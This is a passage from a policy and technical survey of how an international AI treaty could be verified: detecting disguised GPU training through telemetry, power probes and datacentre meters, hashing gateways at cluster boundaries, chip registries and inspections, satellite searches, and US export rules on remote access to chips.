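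Inference involves reading prompts, which needs a lot of arithmetic, and writing answers one token at a time, which depends mostly on memory speed. A busy service handles many requests that start and finish at different times, so its power use rises and falls irregularly.

A single measurement can't reliably distinguish training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic typical of training. A detector therefore has to use how readings change over time.

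### The operator's readings and the verifier's probe

NVIDIA's GPUs report their own power use, temperature and activity through software. But an operator who controls that software can make up the readings, or replay readings from an honest job while a hidden one runs. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari say that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their use. They say a regulator could rely on their monitoring method against a chip's owner only if the hardware protected the readings from tampering, signed them with its own key and checked the monitoring program at start-up. The monitor would then depend on secure boot and attestation, which have failed in other products.

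A verifier can avoid this problem by using its own probe, a coil that clamps around the GPU's power cable and picks up the current's magnetic field. The signal reaches the verifier's recorder without passing through the GPU or the operator's software. To change the recording, the operator has to either change the current, which means changing the GPU's work, or interfere with the probe. The verifier therefore needs access to the site and some way to protect the equipment.

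### Readings from nine types of GPU

Rahman and Tajdari tested how much a verifier could learn from the GPU's own readings if it could trust them. They took nine readings once a second: how busy the GPU and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data traffic to and from the host computer. None of these reveals the model or its training data.

They did 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, with up to eight GPUs in one machine. The runs included ordinary training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, as well as 421 training runs disguised as something else. They used the results to build a *random forest*, a set of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a stretch of readings comes from training.

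The forest classified 30-second stretches with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of the training stretches and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Shortening the stretches to five seconds made almost no difference. A forest trained without data from a particular type of GPU still classified undisguised work on it with at least 99.4% accuracy, so a regulator might not need to rebuild the detector for every new chip.

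The 98.2% includes kinds of disguise that the forest was trained on. To make the test harder, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they designed disguises to beat the current detector and then retrained it on them. This produced 20 families of disguise, and the retrained detector caught all of them.

A real operator might invent a disguise that the verifier had never seen. Rahman and Tajdari therefore left one family of disguises at a time out of the training examples and tested the detector on it. The average accuracy was 92.2%, but the detector caught only 59% of one family from the first round. In the last round, the attacker could study a copy of the previous detector. The detector caught 87% of one family from that round but only 43% of the other, its weakest result. A regulator would have good reason to keep its detector secret, although secrecy would make the detector harder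 for outside experts to check.

Disguised training on several GPUs was much easier to catch, with detection rates of 99.6% or more, because the GPUs had to exchange data. This is encouraging, since training a leading model takes many thousands of chips. But eight GPUs is a very small cluster, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test operators who rewrite the low-level programs that control a GPU's work.

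They also connected one desktop computer to a plug-in power meter. For ordinary jobs, the meter's reading rose almost watt for watt with the GPU's own power reading. Some disguises kept the main processor busy, so the rest of the computer used 180 to 230 watts instead of 68 to 80. The meter's reading included this extra power, but the GPU's did not.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy measurements will become more useful as operators learn to disguise other signs of training, because operators cannot avoid the extra computation that training requires. The measurements help only if the verifier knows how many tokens the chip processed, since an inference service that handles three times as many tokens may use about as much energy as training.

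### A probe on one power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200, a newer relative of the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, taking about 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 openly available language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, and 25 jobs unrelated to AI.

The detector sorted the recordings into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. On a second measure, which weights the three classes equally, the detector scored 0.955 out of 1. The probe could have sampled more slowly, because almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second. With 1/256 as many readings, the detector was still about 95% accurate.

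Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways. They trained the detector on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of them, but only 48% to 88% under the hardest one.

In the disguise that was hardest to detect, the optimiser update took up only about 1% of the five-second recording, so it hardly affected averages over the whole recording. Adding a check for the short dip in current raised detection to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp designed this check for a disguise they had already studied. An operator who knew about the check might try to hide the dip.

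The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A 30-day run would take about 42 days at the lower figure and 98 at the higher. A company racing its competitors might find this too slow, but a state with spare chips might accept it.

Some of the test conditions favoured the detector. Every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update, but a verifier would have to record for longer to capture one if updates came further apart. The inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the token-by-token generation that a real service also does.

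In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later tested versions of this detector on new recordings. The version trained without disguises missed one hidden training run entirely, while the version trained with them caught it but also flagged every recording of prompt reading as training. Kimpson's equipment was different and gave somewhat lower accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data, so this was not an exact repeat of their test. The results still show that a detector built in one laboratory may behave unpredictably on another operator's ordinary work.

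### Comparing the current with declared work

Kimpson took a different approach that needs no examples of training or of disguises. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the verifier looks for anything that differs from the declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had described this idea but left open how well it would work.

The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from a probe on one H200, and worked as follows:

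1. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Kimpson recorded the current during each.
2. An algorithm learned what these recordings looked like. It splits the data at random many times and gives a high score to any recording that soon ends up on its own, because such a recording is unusual.
3. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold at the score that 95% of them stayed below.
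4. The monitor then scored the latest five seconds of current once every second. It raised an alarm when three of five consecutive scores were above the threshold.

Kimpson hid short periods of training between periods of declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 of them, including some that lasted only about five seconds, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the training began, so those cases are weaker evidence that the monitor responds to each new episode.

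The monitor raised one false alarm in about 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, and the alarm came during that time. The chip was writing answers for only 28.5 minutes (0.475 hours), with no false alarms. When an event does not occur during a test, a common rule puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate at about 3 divided by the time watched, which here is 6.3 false alarms an hour. The true rate may be close to zero, but the test was too short to rule out a rate that would overwhelm inspectors at a large data centre.

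An alarm means the work was undeclared, not necessarily that it was training. While the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but does not prove a violation. An operator might have changed its software for good reasons and forgotten to tell the verifier.

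#### The reference recording

The method depends on the recordings of declared work. If something is accidentally missing from them, the verifier will probably notice. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

A reference that contains hidden training is more dangerous, because the monitor then treats some training as normal and raises no alarm. Kimpson added 18 five-second pieces of training to the 340 pieces that set the threshold, so the added pieces made up about 5% of the new total. The monitor then missed one hidden run entirely and gave no sign of a problem.

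A verifier could test the monitor by running known training and checking for an alarm, but the test has to resemble the hidden work that the verifier is worried about. In this case the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so a test using undisguised training would have given false reassurance. Kimpson also recommends that the verifier watch the operator's chips while making the reference, to ensure that the chips do only the declared work.

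References can also go out of date. A reference made from about four minutes of recording on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the run it was recorded from. Recording over several days reduced this problem.

Kimpson used a single model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than those in Gargiulo and Kulp's test. A real operator may run many models, change them often and serve thousands of users at once, and the reference would have to cover all of that. Kimpson did not test disguises that adapted to the monitor, or the type that had worked best in the other two studies. The 100% detection rate is therefore good evidence that the method can work on a known job on one chip, but much weaker evidence that it would work in a data centre whose operator is trying to defeat it.

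### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every GPU would mean installing and guarding a lot of equipment, so a verifier would prefer to measure the power going into a whole building or a large part of it.

The rhythm of training in a cluster's power use should become easier to distinguish from unrelated work as the cluster grows. If 10,000 chips train together, their power use rises and falls in step, so the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip. If they work independently, most of the swings cancel out, and the total swing grows only with the square root of the number of chips, which makes it 100 times that of one chip.

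*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a detector on simulated recordings of datacentre power use. In the simulation, chips that train together compute and exchange data about once a second, but the exact rate drifts as chips heat up or a slow component delays the rest. The detector tracks the changing rate with a method from sonar. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run.

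The meter can be quite simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second. Each reading should average the power over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second would hide a one-second cycle. Many ordinary electricity meters report far less often, so a verifier would probably have to install its own.

The best disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. But training runs last much longer than that, and after a full day the detector had caught 87% of the runs disguised this way, with false alarms on about one in a thousand days of honest use. Nearly all the remaining runs would have escaped this test however long the verifier watched. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguise required 93% more computation to train the model equally well.

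All the power data came from a computer model. Its training part is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the inference part themselves and could not check it against a real facility. Some legitimate work, such as processing large batches of text, may also draw power in a regular rhythm and set off the alarm.

Equipment that smooths a data centre's power use could flatten the signal, and an operator might install it just to protect the electricity grid. The verifier could put a meter between that equipment and the chips. It could also measure the power flowing in and out of the equipment, which would have to follow the rhythm of training to cancel it.

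### How much work the chips did

A treaty might limit the amount of computation as well as the type. Every operation uses energy, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that measuring energy use gives only a loose limit on the amount of computation.

On NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU, the measured energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format. Even within one common format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some data make more circuits switch than others.

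Suppose the verifier knows the number and format of the operations the operator declared. Honest work could use 2.19 picojoules per operation, so the verifier has to accept total energy use at that rate. If the work really used 1.10 picojoules per operation, the operator would have 1.09 left over for each one declared. A hidden operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the operator could run about two hidden operations for each declared one.

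The hidden work also needs time on the chip. In the worst case, the declared work leaves 58% of the period free. If the hidden work uses a format that runs twice as fast, the chip can do 1.16 times as many hidden operations in that time as it could do in the whole period using the declared format. This upper limit assumes that everything favours the operator at once. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity without raising the total energy above what the verifier would accept.

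More information lowers the upper limit. Each row of this table adds a condition to the ones above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit on hidden work, where 1 is the chip's full capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, the amount of declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it on similar hardware at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
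| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a realistic AI workload | 0.071 |
| Background power stays within the range for a chip in use | 0.059 |

The last figure still equals about three weeks of full use a year. It is also hard to reach, because nobody yet has a practical, trustworthy way to monitor a chip's clock speed. Without such monitoring, repeating the work would lower the limit only to about 1. Kimpson and colleagues measured individual A100s and did not extend the calculation to a whole data centre.

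A power meter seems better at showing what type of work chips are running than how much. To rerun the work an operator has declared, the verifier needs a reliable record of it, which a network tap could provide.

### Hashing what crosses the boundary

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that the network traffic most typical of training passes between the chips and stays inside the cluster. A verifier could tap those internal links, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing everything from one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. It suggests keeping random samples or processing the data as it arrives.

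Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping the links between the cluster and the outside world instead. Their *Secure Gateway Device* is designed mainly for data centres that answer customers' requests to language models. It works like this:

1. All traffic in or out of the cluster passes through the device.
2. The device overwrites parts of each message that the operator could use to hide information, such as certain connection numbers. It also sends messages out on a fixed schedule, so that their timing reveals nothing.
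3. It hashes the content and sends only the hash to the verifier.
4. The operator keeps the original content.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. For each one, the operator has to send the matching originals to a guarded facility, which repeats the work and checks that the result has the same hash.

Suppose each hash covers 150 one-token messages. The model writes a 120-token answer and then a 70-token answer. The first hash covers the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The next hash covers the remaining 40 tokens and whatever follows. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the operator sends both prompts and answers to the facility, with a note of where the hash begins and ends.

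The operator can't change the records after a challenge, because the verifier already has their hashes. Suppose the operator secretly trained a model and sent it out disguised as answers to customers. If the verifier challenged one of those records, the operator would have to produce a prompt and an approved model that gave exactly that output.

The device makes the results of hidden training hard to take out of the building, though it does not directly detect the training. Cankaya and colleagues add that if enough declared work passes the check, the verifier can conclude that the chips had little time for anything else. To draw that conclusion, the verifier also has to know how fast the chips can do the declared work and make sure that the operator was not running approved jobs slowly.

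The hashes keep customers' conversations from the verifier only if each hash covers enough text. A model may have a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If a hash covered only one token in a standard message, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possible messages and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest covering at least 10 tokens, or a large group of messages, so that there are too many possibilities to try.

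Storage is affordable. For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the verifier would collect up to 200 million gigabytes of hashes a year, and the operator would keep about 1.26 billion gigabytes of originals. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that drives for the originals would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. These figures assume a separate hash for every token and no compression, so the real amounts could be far smaller.

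### How many records to challenge

To repeat all the work of a large data centre, the verifier would have to build another one of similar size. It can instead repeat a random sample of the work, which can be quite small.

Let *p* be the fraction of records that are false. If the verifier picks one record at random, the chance that it is honest is 1 − *p*. If the verifier picks *k* records independently, the chance that they are all honest is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, or (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

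1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier challenges 3,200. The chance of missing all the false ones is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, so the chance of catching the operator is about 96%. This chance is the same whether the operator has a million records or a trillion. If only 0.01% of the records were false, the verifier would need about ten times as many challenges to have the same chance.

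The formula assumes that challenging a false record always exposes it. If this worked only half the time, each challenge would have a 0.05% chance of exposing a false record instead of 0.1%, and 3,200 challenges would expose at least one about 80% of the time.

Even 0.1% can be a lot of data. The cluster of 100,000 GPUs could send out about 40 gigabytes a second, or nearly 3.5 million gigabytes a day. A secret one-terabyte model would make up only about 0.03% of a day's traffic. If the operator sent it out in false records of ordinary size, 3,200 challenges that day would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one of them, and 16,000 would have about a 99% chance.

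Sending the model out slowly would leave the operator's chance of being caught about the same. If the transfer took 100 days instead of one, false records would make up a share of all records one hundredth as large, but a verifier who made the same number of challenges every day would have a sample 100 times as large.

### Avoiding a processor that both sides must trust

Two rival states would struggle to agree on who should make the gateway. The operator might fear that a device made by the verifier would copy secret data, while the verifier might fear that one made by the operator would produce false hashes. Inspecting the device would not resolve these fears, because inspectors could miss a planted weakness.

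Cankaya and colleagues instead let each side watch the other's equipment using *passive optical splitters*, which divide the light in a fibre so that two parties receive the same signal. A splitter has no processor or software that anyone could secretly reprogram.

The verifier uses its own processor to calculate the hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of everything this processor sends. Since the operator has the original data, it can calculate the same hashes and check that the processor sends nothing else.

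The verifier's processor could still leak information through the timing of its messages. To prevent this, the operator controls a second device that forwards the messages at regular intervals. Another splitter after that device lets the verifier check that the operator has not changed any hashes.

Some connection numbers have to be unpredictable to protect the network from outside attackers. If the operator or the verifier chose these numbers alone, it could use them to send secret messages, so the two choose them together. Each side picks a random number and commits to it before seeing the other's. They then reveal their numbers and combine them digit by digit, writing 0 where the binary digits match and 1 where they differ. If the operator picked 0110 and the verifier picked 1010, the result would be 1100. Neither side can control the result as long as the other picks at random. Both sides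 can then watch the traffic to check that the gateway uses the agreed numbers.

The gateway could use FPGAs, because someone who tampered with one at the factory would have trouble predicting what circuit it would later contain.

### What could still get out

The biggest remaining gap is that the operator could hide information in the model's answers. Repeating AI work on different machines can give slightly different results, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. If the verification facility accepts small differences, the operator can encode information in the choice of words while staying within that tolerance. More random challenges would not solve this, because the altered answers would pass the check.

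Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak up to 40 million bits a second this way. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak in less than three days. They suggest requiring software that gives exactly the same result every time, and say recent work makes this practical without slowing the service much. The operator would also have to record details such as which requests the chips processed together.

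The gateway does little to limit what comes in. An operator could hide instructions or data for a secret job in ordinary-looking prompts. The gateway also works only if every connection passes through it, so someone would have to check the building for other cables, radio transmitters and less obvious routes, such as signals sent through the power lines.

Nobody has yet built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of it in software at about 39 million bits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion bits a second. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that higher speed, and stock exchanges already use FPGA taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues propose a first demonstration with one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking the results, which they think a small team of engineers could build in a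 few months.

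## Chip registries, inspections and the search for undeclared chips

Power probes and network taps work only at sites the verifier knows about. An operator could pass every test at one data centre while training a forbidden model at another. To rule this out, the verifier needs a list of all the chips, a way to check the list against the actual hardware, and a way to search for chips missing from it.

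### From the factory to the scrapyard

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an international directory of who owns each data-centre AI chip. Tracking would start at the factories, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips efficient enough for AI training. Each company that handled the chips afterwards would be responsible for any that went missing while it held them.

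| Stage | Who would report it | What identifies the chip | How the record can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Factory | Wafer and batch numbers | A front company places the order |
| Packaging and testing | Packaging company | Number burned into the chip | Someone writes off working chips as faulty |
| Sale | Server builder and each reseller | Chip number and server serial number | The named buyer is false |
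| Use | Operator | Chip number, read electronically | Labels sit on dummy servers |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | Chip number | Neither reports the sale |
| Scrapping | Operator or recycler | Chip number | Someone sells a "destroyed" chip |

A registry can be wrong from the first stage if buyers hide who they are. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips. A registry could have counted all of those chips correctly and still listed the front companies as the customers instead of Huawei.

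Packaging is harder to watch than manufacture because more companies do it. Suppose a factory sends out wafers containing 100,000 chips and the packaging company registers 92,000 working ones. The other 8,000 may all be faulty, or someone may have stolen some of them, so an inspector would want to see the rejects.

Sales records are reliable only if the people who write them are honest. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that three people named Thai companies as the buyers of servers that were going to China. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), Taiwan has indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior NVIDIA manager, for allegedly helping to forge documents for illegal server exports. Requiring both seller and buyer to report a sale would not help if they were colluding.

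Serial-number labels are easy to fake. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say cameras filmed two people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto dummy servers (Fortune, 2026). One of the accused has pleaded guilty, while Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). A registry should therefore record something the chip can prove electronically, such as the public key that matches its built-in secret. IAPS recommends combining a central registry with location checks, which would show whether a chip was still near its registered address.

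Scrapping will matter more as chips age. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, note that US data centres are already retiring H200s. Shavit would investigate an owner who reported the loss of many chips at once, but small losses are harder to question. If 5% of an owner's 100,000 chips actually failed each year, the owner could report 6% and sell 1,000 working chips. Requiring owners to hand over the remains of chips they report as failed would make this harder.

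### Random inspections

Shavit's inspections depend on firmware that would, at random moments, copy the part of a model's weights that was in the chip's memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would store a hash of it. The random timing would stop the owner from swapping in harmless weights just before each copy.

The verifier would pick chips at random from the directory. An inspector would either visit them or have the owner send them to a neutral site, and would then:

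1. check that the number burned into each chip matches the one requested, which also shows that the owner hasn't sold it;
2. read the stored hashes;
3. look for signs that someone has tampered with the chip.

The owner would then have to explain each hash with a record of the training run it came from, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. A computer that both sides trust would repeat a few short stretches of the training and compare the results. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also proposes a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks and special verification hardware at the sites under inspection. According to the paper, such a system is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

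Checking the training records is the least developed part of Shavit's plan. An owner might, for example, present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit would prevent this by making every run start from random weights that the verifier can reproduce. But researchers have fooled earlier methods for checking training records, and Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem.

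#### How many chips to inspect

Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and the legal limit is about 10²⁵ operations per training run. Copies made before a run reaches the limit do not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. Doing another 10²⁵ operations over the next 30 days would take about 3,800 chips running at full speed. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold at least one incriminating hash. Inspecting a chip picked at random therefore has about a 3.6% chance of exposing the run, and by the sampling formula used for network records, 63 inspections a month give a 90% chance of catching it.

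For a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same owner would need more than 600 inspections a month. Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run. To address this, Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as if they had one owner, which takes many more inspections.

Shavit estimated that catching runs of 10²⁵ operations among 10 million chips worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. There are now about 20 million AI chips, so the number of inspectors would roughly double if the chips were as fast as Shavit assumed. That is still a small organisation by government standards, but export controls have no comparable inspectorate. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using accredited private auditors, but no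 accreditation system exists yet.

#### Why short notice matters

An owner with a week's warning of an inspection could bring back a chip from another country or borrow one from another company. Shavit points out that the owner could also wait until just before the visit to install the logging firmware. To prevent this, the rules could require chips to attest to their firmware version months earlier. Inspectors could also visit several owners on the same day, so that the owners could not pass chips to one another.

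In the Supermicro case, the relabelling allegedly took place before a US Commerce Department check in December 2025, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Shorter notice of the check would have left less time for relabelling. But Fortune reports that the accused had already used the dummies to deceive the company's own auditors, so they might have had some ready anyway.

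Random inspections can only sample chips in the directory, so they can show that a listed chip has disappeared but can't find one that was never listed.

### Reports from cloud companies

A registry records who owns a chip, but the owner may be a cloud company that rents it to someone else. Only the cloud company is likely to know who the customer is and, from its billing records, how much computing power they use.

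Identity checks are the first step. Avellar and Grunewald describe software that searches company filings for hidden owners, and suggest comparing a customer's declared purpose with its actual business. For example, a small furniture importer that wants 5,000 GPUs should attract questions. These checks work before a sale but do not monitor what the customer does later. Tang and Tran cite reports that users linked to China have hidden behind intermediaries in countries with lax rules.

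Some of these checks fall to the companies the rules are meant to control. In January 2026 the United States began to review licence applications to sell H200 chips to China case by case. The rule in the Federal Register makes the Chinese buyer responsible for screening out unauthorised remote users. Tang and Tran doubt that US officials can verify much of this once the chips are in China.

Customers can also avoid being reported by splitting their work. Suppose cloud companies have to report any customer who uses more than 10²⁵ operations on one job. A customer who divides the job equally among ten clusters uses only 10²⁴ on each, so nobody files a report. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran thought the reporting threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch this.

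A lower threshold would cover more honest customers, including universities and start-ups. To connect the pieces of a split job, companies would also have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of use across accounts. If the customer used ten companies, someone would have to combine those companies' records, creating a detailed database of who trains what. Some of the experts replied that ordinary research uses so much less computing power than leading models that even a lower threshold would affect few people. That seems right for a threshold of 10²⁴, but the argument gets weaker as the threshold falls.

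### The US rule of November 2026

For years, the United States did not treat renting out computing power as an export. BIS took this position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and still regulates the rental only indirectly, through the supply of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

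"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the threshold is about 750 H100s.

The rule counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system. It also covers later changes, so an operator who bought chips for local customers may need a licence before moving them to a large Chinese customer. Data centres that already provided such services have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

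A customer could still do a lot of work below the threshold. If 750 H100s each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 13 months. A customer who rented 750 from each of four unrelated data centres could do it in just over three months, if the slow links between them did not delay the work. A supplier that believes a front company's account of its owners may also not have the "knowledge" that triggers the rule.

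The rule could also push some customers back towards smuggling. Tang and Tran warned in February 2026 that if renting becomes harder, companies that still need computing power have more reason to get the chips themselves. That would increase the need for location checks and registries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen this happen before. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how it combines data centres to be among the main issues.

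### Finding undeclared chips

In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: controlling known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They argue that finding hidden chips will fail first as the computing power needed to break the treaty falls.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures for existing chips from Epoch AI, which had identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or about 3 million. Epoch had looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million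 unaccounted for.

Satellites can help find large sites, mainly by showing their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines, which look out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

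Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection is reliable above about 10 MW. They base this on a single image classifier, which found every site above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below. The largest of those four used only 3.2 MW, so the classifier was not tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also do better than one published classifier.

Electricity records are similarly limited as a way to find small data centres. By one estimate, there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses also use about 0.1 MW.

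#### Does finding hidden chips fail first?

The answer depends on how long a hidden site would take to break the limit. This table is based on the assumption that each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| H100s at the site | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
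| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

If the limit is 10²⁷ operations, breaking it takes a site large enough that satellites should find it, unless the owner goes to great lengths to hide it. If the limit is 10²⁵, a site with 1,000 H100s can break it in under ten months, and satellites will probably miss the site. If the limit is 10²⁴, a shipping container can hold enough chips to break it.

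*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The smallest site that satellites reliably detect is about 600 times as large, so enforcing this rule would depend almost entirely on chip records, informants and inspections.

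The other two tasks also get harder as the limit falls, though for different reasons. At known facilities, inspectors can cut the power to a site of any size as a last resort, but a lower limit gives them more sites to cover. By Shavit's method, a limit of 10²⁴ would need about ten times as many inspectors as one of 10²⁵, or more than 2,000 for 10 million chips. A government could run out of money for inspections before they became technically impossible. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that costs would rise, but they assess only technical feasibility.

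Tracking new chips is already failing, at least under export controls. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 chips have been smuggled, enough for 466 hidden sites with 1,000 chips each. Koopmanschap and Barten assume a much stricter system, in which inspectors follow every chip from the factory and governments can halt production if they lose track. Such a system is plausible because the supply chain depends on few companies. Only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines.

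The claim therefore holds for a treaty with strong controls on factories and known data centres. Better tracking can stop new chips from disappearing, but it can't recover those already missing. For today's export controls, poor tracking is the more urgent failure.

A hidden stock of chips loses value if tracking works, because its owner can't replace the old ones. However, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so an old stock could remain dangerous for longer.

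### Whistleblowers and reporters

Epoch AI found its sites through building permits, company documents and satellite images, without the operators' help. Journalists also investigate from outside, as Bloomberg did for its report on Megaspeed's GPUs. Outside reporting can reveal a discrepancy in the records, but someone with legal powers has to resolve it.

Whistleblowers can supply facts that satellites cannot, such as the purpose of a training run or the real owner of a company. A large hidden data centre needs builders, electricians, technicians and AI researchers, any of whom might report it. Scher and colleagues include both whistleblowers and challenge inspections in their plan for finding chips. Challenge inspections let inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The two complement each other because an inspector can act on a tip that gives only an address. Without a right to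 visit undeclared sites, the verifier might be unable to confirm the tip.

People will report violations only if they know the rule, believe someone will act, and can protect themselves and their families. A state that runs a secret project can choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talks. Companies may also send false tips to disrupt a rival's business, so inspectors would need some evidence before shutting anything down.

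Informants are most useful for finding large projects, which satellites can often find anyway. Only two or three people might need to know what a container with 100 GPUs is for.

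## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over it

Most of the location checks, audits and registries described so far are voluntary or only proposed. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some of them a condition of exporting AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, introduced the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) with seven co-sponsors from both parties. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but the annual defence bill included some of its language.

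### Which chips, and when

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covers chips in categories 3A090 and 3A001.z of the U.S. export control list and computers in categories 4A090 and 4A003.z. It also covers any later categories that replace these, so Congress would not need to amend the law each time officials renumber the list.

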